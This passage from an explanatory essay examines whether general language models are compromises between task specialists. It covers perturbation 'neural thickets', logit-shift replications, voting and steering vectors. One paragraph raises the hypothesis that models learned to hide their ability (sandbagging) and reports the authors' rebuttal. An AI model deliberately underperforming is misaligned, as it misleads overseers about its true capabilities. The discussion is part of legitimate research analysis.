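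The average was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese improved each other's results, but sharing made results worse for most pairs. The researchers measured only 80 of the pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

A larger joint model trained on more text can prevent this rise in loss. According to the formula of Longpre and colleagues, a model that serves four times as many languages needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total to keep the same loss on each language. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of 3.84, compared with 4 for training four separate models. Sharing therefore saves about 4% of the training compute, which is close to no saving given the errors in such a fit. Sharing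 saves much more storage, since one model with 1.4 times the parameters replaces four. However, each answer takes about 40% more compute than it would from a separate model.

### Specialists close to the general model

None of these comparisons shows whether a general model is as good at a task as it could be. In March 2026, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, reported that large pretrained models have many better versions of themselves nearby. They added small random changes to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, then tested each changed model. The solution density is the probability that such a change improves the score s by at least m:

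δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here θ is the original weights and ε is the random change, which has a standard deviation σ of 0.005 for each weight. Solution density rose steadily with model size. Improvements were so rare in the smallest models that finding them required a directed search such as gradient descent, while random guessing found them easily in the largest models.

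The second question was whether the same changes help every task. The researchers tested 500 random changes on seven tasks from mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and ranked the changes on each. They then averaged the correlations C_jk between the rankings for tasks j and k, and defined spectral discordance as

D = 1 − (1 / M(M − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} C_jk

where M is the number of tasks. If the changes that are best for one task are also best for all the others, D is 0. If the rankings are unrelated, it is 1. Discordance also rose with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the changed models are specialists, which do better on some tasks and worse on others, and that the original is a jack of all trades.

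This would make the general model a compromise. At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes for the separate tasks cancel, but each one can still be steep. A small experiment fits this idea. After a network had learned to continue several kinds of curve, such as waves and straight lines, a random change could make it better at straight lines. A network that had learned only straight lines was already nearly perfect at them.

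However, the discordance measure D is weaker evidence for a compromise than it seems. A value of 1 means that a change's effect on one task is unrelated to its effect on another, not that helping one hurts the other. If changes that helped one task hurt the others on average, D would be above 1, up to a maximum of 7/6 with seven tasks. The rankings also compare the changed models with one another, so a model can rank low on a task and still beat the original. Finally, random errors in the test scores weaken the correlations and raise D even if the models don't specialise.

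Rising discordance may even be a good sign for sharing. For very small changes, the effect on a task depends on the angle between the change and the task's gradient, so D is roughly one minus the average cosine between the gradients of different tasks. A value near 1 would mean that the gradients are close to right angles, as the fifth view predicts for large models. One could then improve all the tasks together, so the original model would not yet be a compromise between them. The changes in this experiment were probably too large for the approximation to be accurate.

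### Formatting, voting and constant shifts

Gan and Isola also built a practical method on these results. It tries thousands of random changes to a model, keeps the 50 best versions and combines their answers by vote. On most tasks it matched or beat standard training methods. But a benchmark can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, so they checked where the gains came from. On GSM8K, the method made a 3-billion-parameter model correct on an additional 31.3% of the questions. About three-fifths of that gain (19.0% of the questions) came only from fixing the format, not from better reasoning. For the other 12.3%, the method fixed the answer itself.

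They also consider whether the original models had learned to hide their ability, a behaviour that a random change might undo. They reply that the method also worked on OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public and include nothing that would teach a model to hide its ability.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains without changing any weights. They added a random but fixed number to the logit of each token, so each version of the model gave words slightly different probabilities. They then selected the best versions and combined their answers by vote, as before. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of random changes to the weights. A vote among ordinary answers sampled from the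 original model, without any selection, gave 77.7%.

So most of the gain seems to come from choosing among varied answers, which is little evidence for or against specialists in the surrounding weights. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that such specialists exist, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters. Voting also doesn't explain all of the gain. When Gan and Isola trained a single 1.5-billion-parameter model on the answers of its 50 selected versions, it scored 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 58.8% for the original and 76.4% for the vote. One model of the same size can therefore do much better on this task than the general one, although part of that gain may again come from formatting.

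Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured the gap to specialists more directly in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, published the next month. They froze 18 language models and trained one vector per layer for each of 17 tasks, including BoolQ. Each vector is added to the residual stream at every position and is the same for every input. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that can change the computation differently for each input, reached 74.5%.

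A second study attributes the thickets to chance. Each behaviour appears when the model's internal shift falls within a certain range, and a random change to the weights sometimes produces such a shift. The study tried 300 random changes on GSM8K and kept the best 20. In 12 of the 18 models, at least one of these still helped on new questions. Across a separate set of nine behaviours, the search succeeded more often where the range was wider. There may therefore be fewer specialists near a model's weights than the first study suggested.

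The general models score more than 12 points below the best specialists within reach. Limited capacity can't be the main reason, because all 17 specialists use the same frozen weights, and for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each needs only about 40,000 numbers of its own. The specialists also trained on labelled examples of their tasks, from which they could learn what kind of answer the benchmark expects, while the general models had no such training. To measure how much of the gap comes from sharing, Gröger and colleagues' experiment would need one more model, with a single set of vectors trained on all 17 tasks together. If that model also reached about 74.6%, the gap would be due to the general models' lack of training on these tasks rather than to sharing.
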